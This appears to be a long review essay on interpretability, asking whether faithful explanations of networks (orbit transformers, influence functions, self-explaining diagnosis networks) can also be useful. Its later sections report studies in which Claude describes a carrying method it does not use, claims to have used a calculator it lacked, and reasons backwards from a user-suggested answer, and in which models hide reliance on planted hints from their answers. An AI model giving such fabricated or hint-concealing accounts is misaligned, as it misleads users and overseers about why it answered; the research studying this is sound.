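To multiply 2 by 6 on a 7-hour clock, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The number with exponent 5 is 5, which is correct because 2 × 6 = 12, and 12 is 5 on that clock. The exponents go round a six-hour clock, so a network can add them with dials as before. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they could describe how the network represents them with a few frequencies, and its neurons fell into clear groups. An analyst who didn't know this technique could have wrongly concluded that the network had no short description. Some networks that look like patchworks today may also have short descriptions that nobody has found yet.

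But an account can be short and faithful without being relevant to the people who ask for it. The clock method can be described briefly, and the tests of it on the small transformer are about as good as such tests get, but no teacher would use it to explain addition. A child who wants to know why 8 + 7 is 15 needs an explanation that involves making a ten or carrying a one. The language model Claude gives roughly the same explanation of how it adds, although it uses a different method internally. The carrying method is short and relevant to the child, but it would be false as an account of any of these networks.

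Nanda and colleagues needed the sines and cosines, however, because they wanted to know why the network's accuracy jumped so late in training. The formulas let them watch the rule develop thousands of passes before the test scores improved. A long account can be relevant too. An engineer trying to repair a model's subtraction would want to know which heuristics apply to the failed problems and which of those heuristics give the right answer too little support. Even a list of 3,200 neurons would be usable if a program could search it.

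## Can a network predict orbits well without containing the law of gravity?

Planetary orbits are close to a direct test of Elton's argument. A short, known rule generates the data, and a network can learn to predict the data almost perfectly. If the network applies the rule, a faithful explanation of the network could be a line of physics, but if it predicts in some other way, the explanation might be as long and unhelpful as Elton expects. Elton's claim is about complicated real-world data, so a network that missed the rule even for something as simple as orbits would be good evidence for his claim.

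There are at least two short ways to describe an orbit. Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which tells an astronomer where a planet will go but not why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

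### Good forecasts, bad forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network received positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions on new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

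Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe to test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. They fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, on small new datasets and watched how it generalised, without looking inside it. Many answers are consistent with a small dataset, so the ones a network gives reveal its inductive bias.

It is easiest to follow with a walker on a row of five squares, who starts on square 1. An input is a list of moves, and the "state" is the square where the walker ends up. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, show the network the labels for 100 lists of moves, and ask it to label other lists. Then they start again with new random labels, 100 times in all. A network that uses the walker's position should pass two tests:

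- It should *respect state*. The lists "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end on square 2, so they should always get the same label.
- It should *distinguish state*. The lists "right" and "right, right" end on different squares, so they should often get different labels.

Write $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label that the network gives to input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the state. The two measures are then

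$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

A network that gave every input the same label would respect state perfectly but not distinguish it at all, so the probe needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues report each measure rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

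On the five squares, a transformer that always predicted legal moves scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory after each input, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62. It scored lower at distinguishing two boards when they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than when they didn't (0.63). So it seems to have tracked little more of the board than it needed to find a legal move.

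A network with low scores can still have learned something useful. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as good as the Othello-trained one. But when both networks learned to tell which player had more pieces on the board, the one with Othello training got 96% right and the other 75%. Vafa and colleagues do find that their scores correlate with performance on tasks like this, but the correlation evidently allows large exceptions.

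An orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

The force experiment makes the failure more concrete. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the paths of the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions:

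| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them don't include distance. Simplifying the training data to pairs of bodies with similar masses didn't help, and gave a force proportional to $m_1/e^{r}$.

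Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, meaning that it has piecemeal heuristics instead of one general law. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. One network made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from the same test set. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no short formula fits well. The second formula, for example, is practically constant if masses are in solar masses, because even the heaviest simulated planets have only a thousandth of the sun's mass. The safer conclusion is that the search could not find a short description of the network's force predictions, which is still what Elton would expect.

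The control experiment is a bigger problem for Elton's argument. To check that the task was possible, Vafa and colleagues tried a method that had access to the true state and predicted each force from the two labelled cases with the most similar states. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law for all five samples. The method only interpolates between similar cases, yet a short formula describes its outputs well. As with the squaring rule and the join-the-dots model, the formula has high output fidelity but does not describe the mechanism. The method had the right measure of similarity, which the transformer apparently lacked.

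A model can also contain a law and fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 lists of 450 positions, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training data, but most of their answers were poor.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Each bin was a separate symbol with its own list of 768 numbers, initially random. These initial numbers did not indicate that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, so the network had to learn from examples how the bins were arranged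 in space.

The network learned the map only roughly. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear readout, a weighted sum of the 768 numbers that estimates the coordinate. It reached an $R^2$ of about 0.86, leaving about 14% of the variation unexplained. When they plotted a circular orbit using the readouts, it came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that doesn't represent distance accurately can't calculate the force accurately. But later layers might contain a better map, or one that a linear readout misses. The network's forecasts were far too good to have been made without tracking the planets' positions.

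In smaller experiments on sine waves, the map's error depended on the amount of training data $D$ and the number of bins $V$ roughly as

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Seven thousand bins give fine resolution but require a lot of data.

Continuous coordinates avoid this problem, but they make forecasts of many steps unstable. The network uses its own predictions as inputs, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size they tried.

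They then used linear readouts to find out which physical quantities the improved networks represented. The answer depended on how many past positions a network could see:

| Past positions | Readout of forces ($R^2$) | Readout of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A little arithmetic shows why two positions push a network towards forces. Without any force, a planet would carry on in a straight line, covering the same distance in the next step as in the last. Gravity bends the path. In the units of these simulations, where $G$ times the sun's mass is 1, the next position is approximately

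$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}.$$

Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199) in a time step of 0.2. Continuing in a straight line for another step would take it to (0.960, 0.397). Adding the force times $\Delta t^2$ changes that to (0.921, 0.389), which matches the true position to three decimals. A network given only two positions has to compute this correction somehow. It can't use Kepler's method, because determining an ellipse with the sun at a focus by geometry alone takes at least three points.

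A network given 100 noisy positions can average out much of the noise by fitting one ellipse through all of them. Liu and colleagues found that longer windows gave more accurate forecasts, even though the networks with longer windows represented forces less well.

The description "It fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it" is short and useful to an astronomer who wants to know where to point a telescope, but not to a physicist who wants to know what holds the planet in its orbit. A network can therefore lack the law of gravity without being a collection of special cases. In a related result, *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that frequencies inside a network of a different design scaled with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, nearly the −1.5 of Kepler's third law, although nobody had given the network any physical labels.

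Like the two networks that drew the skull, the two orbit networks learned different mechanisms from similar data. They differed mainly in the length of the window, but a faithful account would describe geometry for one and forces for the other. How useful such an account is, and to whom, depends on what the network has learned, and designers can influence what it learns.

There are two reasons to be careful with the word "Newtonian", however. Liu and colleagues gave the sun the same mass in every orbit, which simplified the task. The stars in Vafa's simulations have between half and five times the sun's mass, and a network can't infer a star's mass from two positions, so a window of two wouldn't be enough there. We also don't know how the two-position network gets from position to force. It might apply an inverse-square rule, or it might store the force at many distances and interpolate between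 the nearest ones. "It calculates the force and updates the position" would be true in both cases, but in the second, a full account of the mechanism would include a long table of stored forces.

### Behaviour after fine-tuning, and what the network held before

Vafa and colleagues test how a network behaves after fine-tuning, while Liu and colleagues read a network's internal representations without retraining it. Both methods can mislead. A readout, for example, shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues object that if several different descriptions of the state can be read from a network, a readout can't show which of them matters. A stronger test would be to change the network's representation of the force and check whether the predicted position changes accordingly.

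Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and argue that fine-tuning erased physics the network had contained. Before fine-tuning, a linear readout from one of the later layers correlated at 0.91 with the true force on test systems unlike the training data. After fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions correlated at only 0.05. For Jupiter the correlation was about −0.9, as if the sun pushed the planet away. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and information about speed and distance became harder to find inside the network.

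The opposite error is also possible. Internò and colleagues' networks predicted a supernova simulation poorly, but fine-tuning still raised the correlation with the target quantity from about 0.2 to 0.71, presumably because they learned the answer during the test.

So the original transformer may have contained more physics than its behaviour suggested, but Internò and colleagues didn't find the exact form of Newton's law either. Their best formula for the readout was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover term made of sines, and two simpler candidates had no $1/r^2$ term. I'd call that only a rough trace of the law.

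Readouts have a further drawback for learning physics from a network because, as Liu and colleagues point out, one has to know in advance what to look for. They could search for forces because Newton had already defined them, but an astronomer in 1650 with the same network would have had no reason to do so.

### Building in some of the physics

The law of gravity is much easier to search for in a network that has a separate part for the force. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) built such a network and trained it on 30 years of real positions for 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons).

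Their network considers every pair of bodies. A small network inside it takes the displacement between the two and an adjustable number for each body, and outputs a vector representing the force of one on the other. The force in the other direction is always equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. The network adds up all the forces on a body and divides by that body's adjustable number to get its acceleration. This is Newton's second law, with the number in the role of mass. Training only has to determine the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

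Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the small inner network. Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of simplicity and accuracy among more than a hundred million candidate formulas. The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the inner network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%.

The formula also forecast the orbits better than the network it came from. The network's orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months, whereas the formula with refitted masses did as well over three years as Newton's law with the correct masses. The interpretation was more useful partly because it left out the network's errors, and so wasn't perfectly faithful to the network. Accuracy about the model did conflict with relevance here, but much more mildly than in the cases Elton has in mind. The formula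 was close enough to the network for the researchers to find it, and where the two differed, the formula was better for anyone interested in planets.

Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law of gravity only because of what they had built in, including Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that space has no preferred direction. They also chose convenient units and coordinates. They could tell which choices worked because the law of gravity was already known.

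Building in less physics has a smaller effect. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept a transformer with 7,000 bins but changed how they trained it. When they fine-tuned a plain version on 25 known forces per orbit, its predicted forces had an average directional agreement of 0.34 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. A version that used positions relative to the star, and that had also learned to predict how its representation of each body would change, reached 0.54. This is still far from matching Newton's law, and each version was trained only once.

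The kind of physics added also matters. Christou and colleagues trained some networks to output a planet's angular momentum, a measure of its rotation around the star that stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. Training on a comparable quantity that doesn't stay constant raised the error to 2.02, although the results varied widely between runs. A designer would have to guess which quantity to use in a field where nobody knows which ones stay constant.

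## Can training examples or a network's own words give explanations that are both faithful and useful?

If a network predicts by blending training cases, naming those cases would explain the prediction. Doctors and judges often reason from earlier cases, so such an explanation could be both faithful and easy to follow. Elton himself proposes having the network explain its decisions in terms its users already know. Researchers have now tried both ideas, including on large language models.

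### Neighbours with weights

Shekkizhar and Ortega (2020), in *DeepNNK*, built a classifier that explicitly combines training examples to make each prediction. They replaced a trained network's last layer, which normally turns the network's features into a class, with a procedure that finds similar training images and averages their labels.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the representation of a new image and $\phi(x_i)$ for those of its nearest training images (50 of them in the published examples). The procedure looks for nonnegative weights $\theta_i$ that rebuild the new representation from the old ones as closely as possible, then uses the same weights to average the labels $y_i$:

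$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta \ge 0} \Big\lVert \phi(x) - \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi(x_i) \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \hat y(x) = \frac{\sum_i \theta_i\, y_i}{\sum_i \theta_i}.$$

Most of the weights come out as zero, because an image that closely resembles one already in use adds nothing. Suppose the candidates are two cat photographs, A and B, and a dog photograph, C. On a scale where 1 means identical, the new image has a similarity of 0.9 to A, 0.8 to B and 0.8 to C. A and B have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.6 to C. The best weights are 0.66 for A, 0 for B and 0.41 for C, so the output is 62% cat and 38% dog. An average weighted by similarity alone would give 68% cat, because it would count almost the same photograph twice.

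On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this classifier was about as accurate as the networks it came from, reaching 97.3% with a large network. So replacing the last layer with something a person can inspect reduced accuracy little, if at all, on this dataset.

The explanation is faithful to that last step, since those images and weights produce the output. But the earlier layers determine which images count as similar, and they are as hard to understand as before. A radiologist who learned that a diagnosis came mostly from two earlier scans would still have to work out what the three scans had in common. If a hospital kept the network's original last layer and used the neighbours only as an explanation, good agreement between the two would establish only output fidelity.

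The neighbours are more obviously useful to people who maintain the training data. In one of Shekkizhar and Ortega's examples, the neighbours included near-duplicate photographs, which a developer might want to remove. Shekkizhar and Ortega also found that images altered to fool a network had fewer neighbours on average than ordinary images, and that some altered images landed among images of an entirely different class. These differences might be a better warning sign than the convex hull.

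Shekkizhar and Ortega didn't test whether the neighbours help users. Elton cites a 2020 experiment in which Hase and Bansal asked people to predict a model's behaviour using several kinds of explanation, including one that compares a new case with prototypes from the training data. According to Elton, the only improvement came from a different method, on tabular data. But Hase and Bansal also reported that prototypes helped people predict how the model would respond when an input changed. There is little evidence either way, and doctors aren't trying to predict a model's behaviour. A radiologist who sees a similar nodule from an earlier patient, along with the biopsy result, learns something about nodules even if the comparison doesn't explain the network.

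### What would change without this example?

Most networks have no list of weighted neighbours to show. For these, researchers can ask how the output would differ if a given example had been missing from the training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain the network without it, which is far too expensive to repeat for every example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

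$$\mathcal I(z,z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal L(\theta^*,z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal L(\theta^*,z).$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the case to explain, $\mathcal L$ is the error on a single case and $\theta^*$ is the list of trained weights. The gradient on the right describes how the error on $z$ changes with each weight. $H$, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the average training error, or how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from $\theta^*$. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ estimates how far the weights would move if $z$ counted for slightly less, and the remaining gradient converts that movement into a change in the error on $z'$. A positive score means the model would do worse on $z'$ without $z$. Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates the effect of removing $z$ altogether.

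For the one-weight model that learned to double its input from the cases 1, 2, 3 and 4, Domingos's formula attributed more than half of the answer for 10 to the case 4. Influence functions give every case an influence of zero, because the model fits them all perfectly and further training on any of them would not change the weight. Both results are correct, since Domingos's formula adds up contributions made during training and influence functions estimate the effect of removing a case.

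Now suppose someone had recorded the answer for 4 as 9 instead of 8. The weight would settle at about 2.13, and the answer for 10 would be 21.3. When the formula is applied to that answer instead of an error, it predicts that removing the faulty case would lower the answer to 20.7, but retraining without the case lowers it to 20. The predicted change is in the right direction but less than half the right size, because the formula describes a tiny change and removing one case out of four is a large one. This particular problem mostly goes away with thousands of cases.

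The formula has other problems in deep networks that more data won't fix. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the error rises in every direction. Developers rarely train a network that far, and the error surface often has flat or downward-curving directions. The standard repairs make the formula computable but, according to work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, also change what it estimates. For a network the size of FaceNet, with 140 million weights, $H$ would have about 20 quadrillion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

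Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one training example might not be what people want. Retraining a network on the same data gives somewhat different results each time, and that variation can be larger than the effect of a single example. Also, if a network learned something from ten near-identical records, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so all ten look unimportant.

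Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small language models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For a grammatical pattern such as "the boy hurt himself" rather than "herself", they trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained the pattern. They then looked at test sentences that only the first model handled correctly. The removed sentences had presumably taught the first model the pattern, so a good method should rank them as the most influential.

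The best method worked well on the largest model for sentences like "there are few cars", where up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives like "himself". A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time, though it did worse than influence functions on most of the other tests. These rankings also relied on comparing the correct sentence with a matching incorrect one. The correct sentence alone wasn't enough for two of the four patterns, including reflexives, and someone asking about an ordinary output has no incorrect version to compare it with.

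Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the pattern in some way. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The results look odder for facts such as the capital of France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the most influential sentences mentioned both things the fact connected, such as the country and the city, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

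The retraining results suggest that this finding is partly accurate and not just a fault of the method. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training text supported well. The researchers retrained it without the sentences that mentioned both halves of such a fact, and without many that mentioned only one. The new model no longer recalled 261 of the facts but still recalled about 400. The filters probably missed some sentences, but the model's recall of many facts doesn't seem to depend on the sentences that state them. If so, no short list of training sentences would faithfully explain why the model names Paris as the capital of France. Elton would expect something close to this, although the model may be generalising from related facts rather than blending neighbours.

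The usual tests of these methods also fail to separate faithfulness from relevance. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two of them. One tests faithfulness to the training process by retraining models on random subsets of the data and checking whether the influence scores predicted the new outputs. The other checks whether the scores rank known supporting examples first, which is closer to a test of relevance because it assumes that the examples that caused an answer are the ones a person would cite for it. If a model learned a fact indirectly, a method could fail this second test even though it correctly identified the examples that caused the answer.

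The evidence that influence estimates are faithful is mixed for large language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed their weight. Different methods can also identify different data as influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. That would matter in a dispute over whose data a model had used.

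Another limitation of influence functions is that they describe how a network came to have its weights, not how it uses them to compute an output. This is useful to an engineer hunting for mislabelled scans, but it mostly doesn't help a patient who wants to know what in her scan led to the diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues found that most patients' records hardly affect a medical network's confidence about them, which suggests that influence functions would often give her a very long list of tiny contributions.

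### A branch for the diagnosis and a branch for the reasons

Elton's self-explaining network has two outputs. In the example, a network examines lung nodules in CT scans, and its shared early layers feed two branches. The diagnosis branch predicts whether the nodule is cancerous, while the explanation branch scores visual attributes that clinicians consider relevant, such as roundness and spiky edges. Two groups had already built networks like this and argued that the attributes explain the diagnosis because both branches use the same early layers. Elton objects that this doesn't follow, because the diagnosis branch might ignore everything that the explanation branch uses.

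To check, Elton proposes measuring how closely each attribute is related to the diagnosis through the last shared layer. The measure uses mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent and grows as one tells us more about the other:

$$\text{MI}(X,Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

If the shared layer has $N$ units $L_1, \dots, L_N$, the diagnosis is $D$ and the attribute is $A_j$, the score is

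$$R(A_j) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{MI}(L_i, D)\;\text{MI}(L_i, A_j).$$

A unit adds a lot to the score only if it is informative about both the diagnosis and the attribute. The score would detect a network whose branches had nothing in common, but it can't establish that the network uses the attribute. For example, a shared layer might have two units, one that is on for spiky nodules and one that is on for large ones. Half of all nodules are spiky and half are large, and we want the score for spikiness, with information measured in bits.

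| Nodules in the data | How the network diagnoses cancer | Score for spikiness | Does it use spikiness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky ones are always the large ones | If large | 2 | No |
| Spikiness and size are unrelated | If large | 0 | No |
| Spikiness and size are unrelated | If spiky or large, but not both | 0 | Yes |

The score in the first row is as high as it can be, although the diagnosis branch takes no input from the spikiness unit. The bank model that seemed to use income was misleading in the same way. The rule in the last row is medically absurd, but it shows that the score can also miss an attribute the network relies on. Neither unit alone is informative about the diagnosis, because the diagnosis depends on their combination.

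Elton claims only that the score can verify that the explanation is *related* to the diagnosis, and notes that it doesn't measure how information flows through the network. To find out whether the network uses spikiness, one would have to change the spikiness unit and see whether the diagnosis changes. Elton also suggests training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this model does worse than the network, the network is probably using something that the explanation leaves out.

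The system would also report how uncertain it was about the diagnosis and, separately, about the explanation. It could estimate both with little computation by running the network several times, with different randomly chosen units switched off each time, and measuring how much each output varies. A doctor could then see when a confident diagnosis came with an uncertain explanation. Together with the warning for unfamiliar inputs, this would help users judge when to trust the system, even if the reasons it gave were incomplete.

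The harder problem is that the explanation branch is trained on clinicians' ratings of the nodules, so it learns to describe a nodule as a clinician would. Its description, such as "spiky edges", can match a clinician's perfectly and be true of the nodule regardless of how the diagnosis branch reaches its diagnosis.

### How Claude says it adds

Language models learn to explain themselves in much the same way, from text in which people explain things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared such an explanation with what happened inside the model. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a substitute model built from 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. They then tested their conclusions by changing those features in the original model.

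When Claude added 36 and 59, two sets of features worked in parallel. One estimated the sum, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other computed only the last digit, but exactly. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, which combines with the estimate to give 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they checked the internal features again in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths, so Claude had given the explanation a teacher would give rather than an account of what it had done.

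Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add by a separate process that nobody wrote down. In this case, the faithful account can be summarized briefly. It also led to a prediction that the carrying story wouldn't. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active when Claude was about to complete the publication year of a journal article, because the volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

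Reasoning that a model writes before its answer might have caused that answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards can't have. Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and they can read their earlier steps as they go. Lindsey and colleagues found that this reasoning was only sometimes genuine. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude really did compute the square root of 64 along the way. But when asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. In another version of the problem, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested a final answer of 4. Claude worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match it.

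These are single cases, and tracing them takes a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even for those prompts it captures only a small part of the mechanism.

### How often does the stated reasoning mention the cause?

A model's true internal reasoning may be too complex to work out, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out, so researchers need an indirect test to measure faithfulness on thousands of answers. They commonly ask a question, ask it again with a misleading hint, and look at the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint almost certainly influenced those answers, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

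In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging its dependence on the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and wasn't reliably higher for bigger ones.

The result also depended on the kind of hint and the method of counting. Young's second method first searched for telltale words, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It gave an overall figure of 82.6%.

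| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

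The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that nearly half of them did not acknowledge relying on that opinion. A model can mention the real cause and still present its conclusion as independently reasoned. The lower figure is probably more informative for someone deciding how much to trust the answer.

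Young's hints were also explicit, which may have made them easier to acknowledge, so acknowledgement rates could be lower for subtler influences. Most users read only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which analyses the same data, found that in 55.4% of the influenced cases the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, so the explanation given to users was less faithful than the reasoning.

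A planted hint is only one of many possible causes of a model's answer, so checking whether the model's explanation mentions the hint doesn't establish how accurately it describes the other causes, or how accurate the model's explanations are on ordinary questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs.

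### Explanations that predict without describing

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something more practical, namely whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Then they changed one or two details, such as the patient's age, and asked five other language models to predict the new answer, with and without the original explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

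$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 0.3. Scores across the 18 models ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

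*From Plausible to Actionable* considers real introspection unlikely, and the addition example supports that view, but the findings do not conflict. A model that gives a lot of weight to age when it judges a patient may also do so when it writes about the patient, without observing its own computation. Its explanation would then be a good guide to its behaviour for the same reason that a person's stated opinions often are.

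Mayne and colleagues therefore measure something closer to output fidelity than to mechanistic faithfulness. Someone who believed Claude's story about carrying the 1 would still predict its answers to easy sums correctly. For many users, an explanation that predicts the model's output is enough. A doctor who wants to know whether the model would have said the same about an older patient, for example, doesn't need a description of features and layers.

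But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that the numbers were equal and that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In general, though, race, sex and age weren't the details that models described worst. In a task about predicting people's incomes, for example, education and occupation caused more misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues think that the models mostly had trouble putting their criteria into words and weren't hiding a bias.

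The observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as language models. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, and had to guess how the model would answer a related question. They guessed better when they also read the model's explanation. The questions were general-knowledge puzzles, like whether Aristotle used a laptop, so it isn't clear how much the result would carry over to medicine. When language models did the guessing, explanations that the model wrote after answering helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning. The weaker of the two guessing models gained about twice as much as the stronger one, which could already predict many of the answers without help.

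### Cases as a check on words

Suppose a network classifies a lung nodule as probably cancerous. With DeepNNK's last layer, it could show a radiologist the few training scans that produced this output. She can be sure these scans determined the result, but she has to work out for herself what they have in common, which might be the shape of the nodule, the patient's build or the make of the scanner. With an explanation branch, the network could output the statement that the nodule has spiky edges. She knows what that means and why it matters, but she can't be sure that the spiky edges influenced the diagnosis.

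Training examples and the network's own words could be used together, since each supplies what the other lacks. If spiky edges drive the diagnosis, the neighbours with the largest weights should mostly have spiky edges too, and a radiologist can check that by looking. If they are all smooth, the stated reason is suspect. Finding only spiky neighbours would support the stated reason but not prove it, because spiky nodules might also tend to be large. An engineer could then edit the scan to smooth the edges without changing the size, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

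## Do more faithful explanations help the people who use or repair a model?

A radiologist uses an explanation to help decide whether to accept a network's answer, while an engineer uses one to help find or fix a fault. Researchers have tested both uses, mostly by comparing performance with and without an explanation. If Elton is right, faithful explanations should help engineers more than they help doctors, but so far neither group has benefited reliably.

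### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

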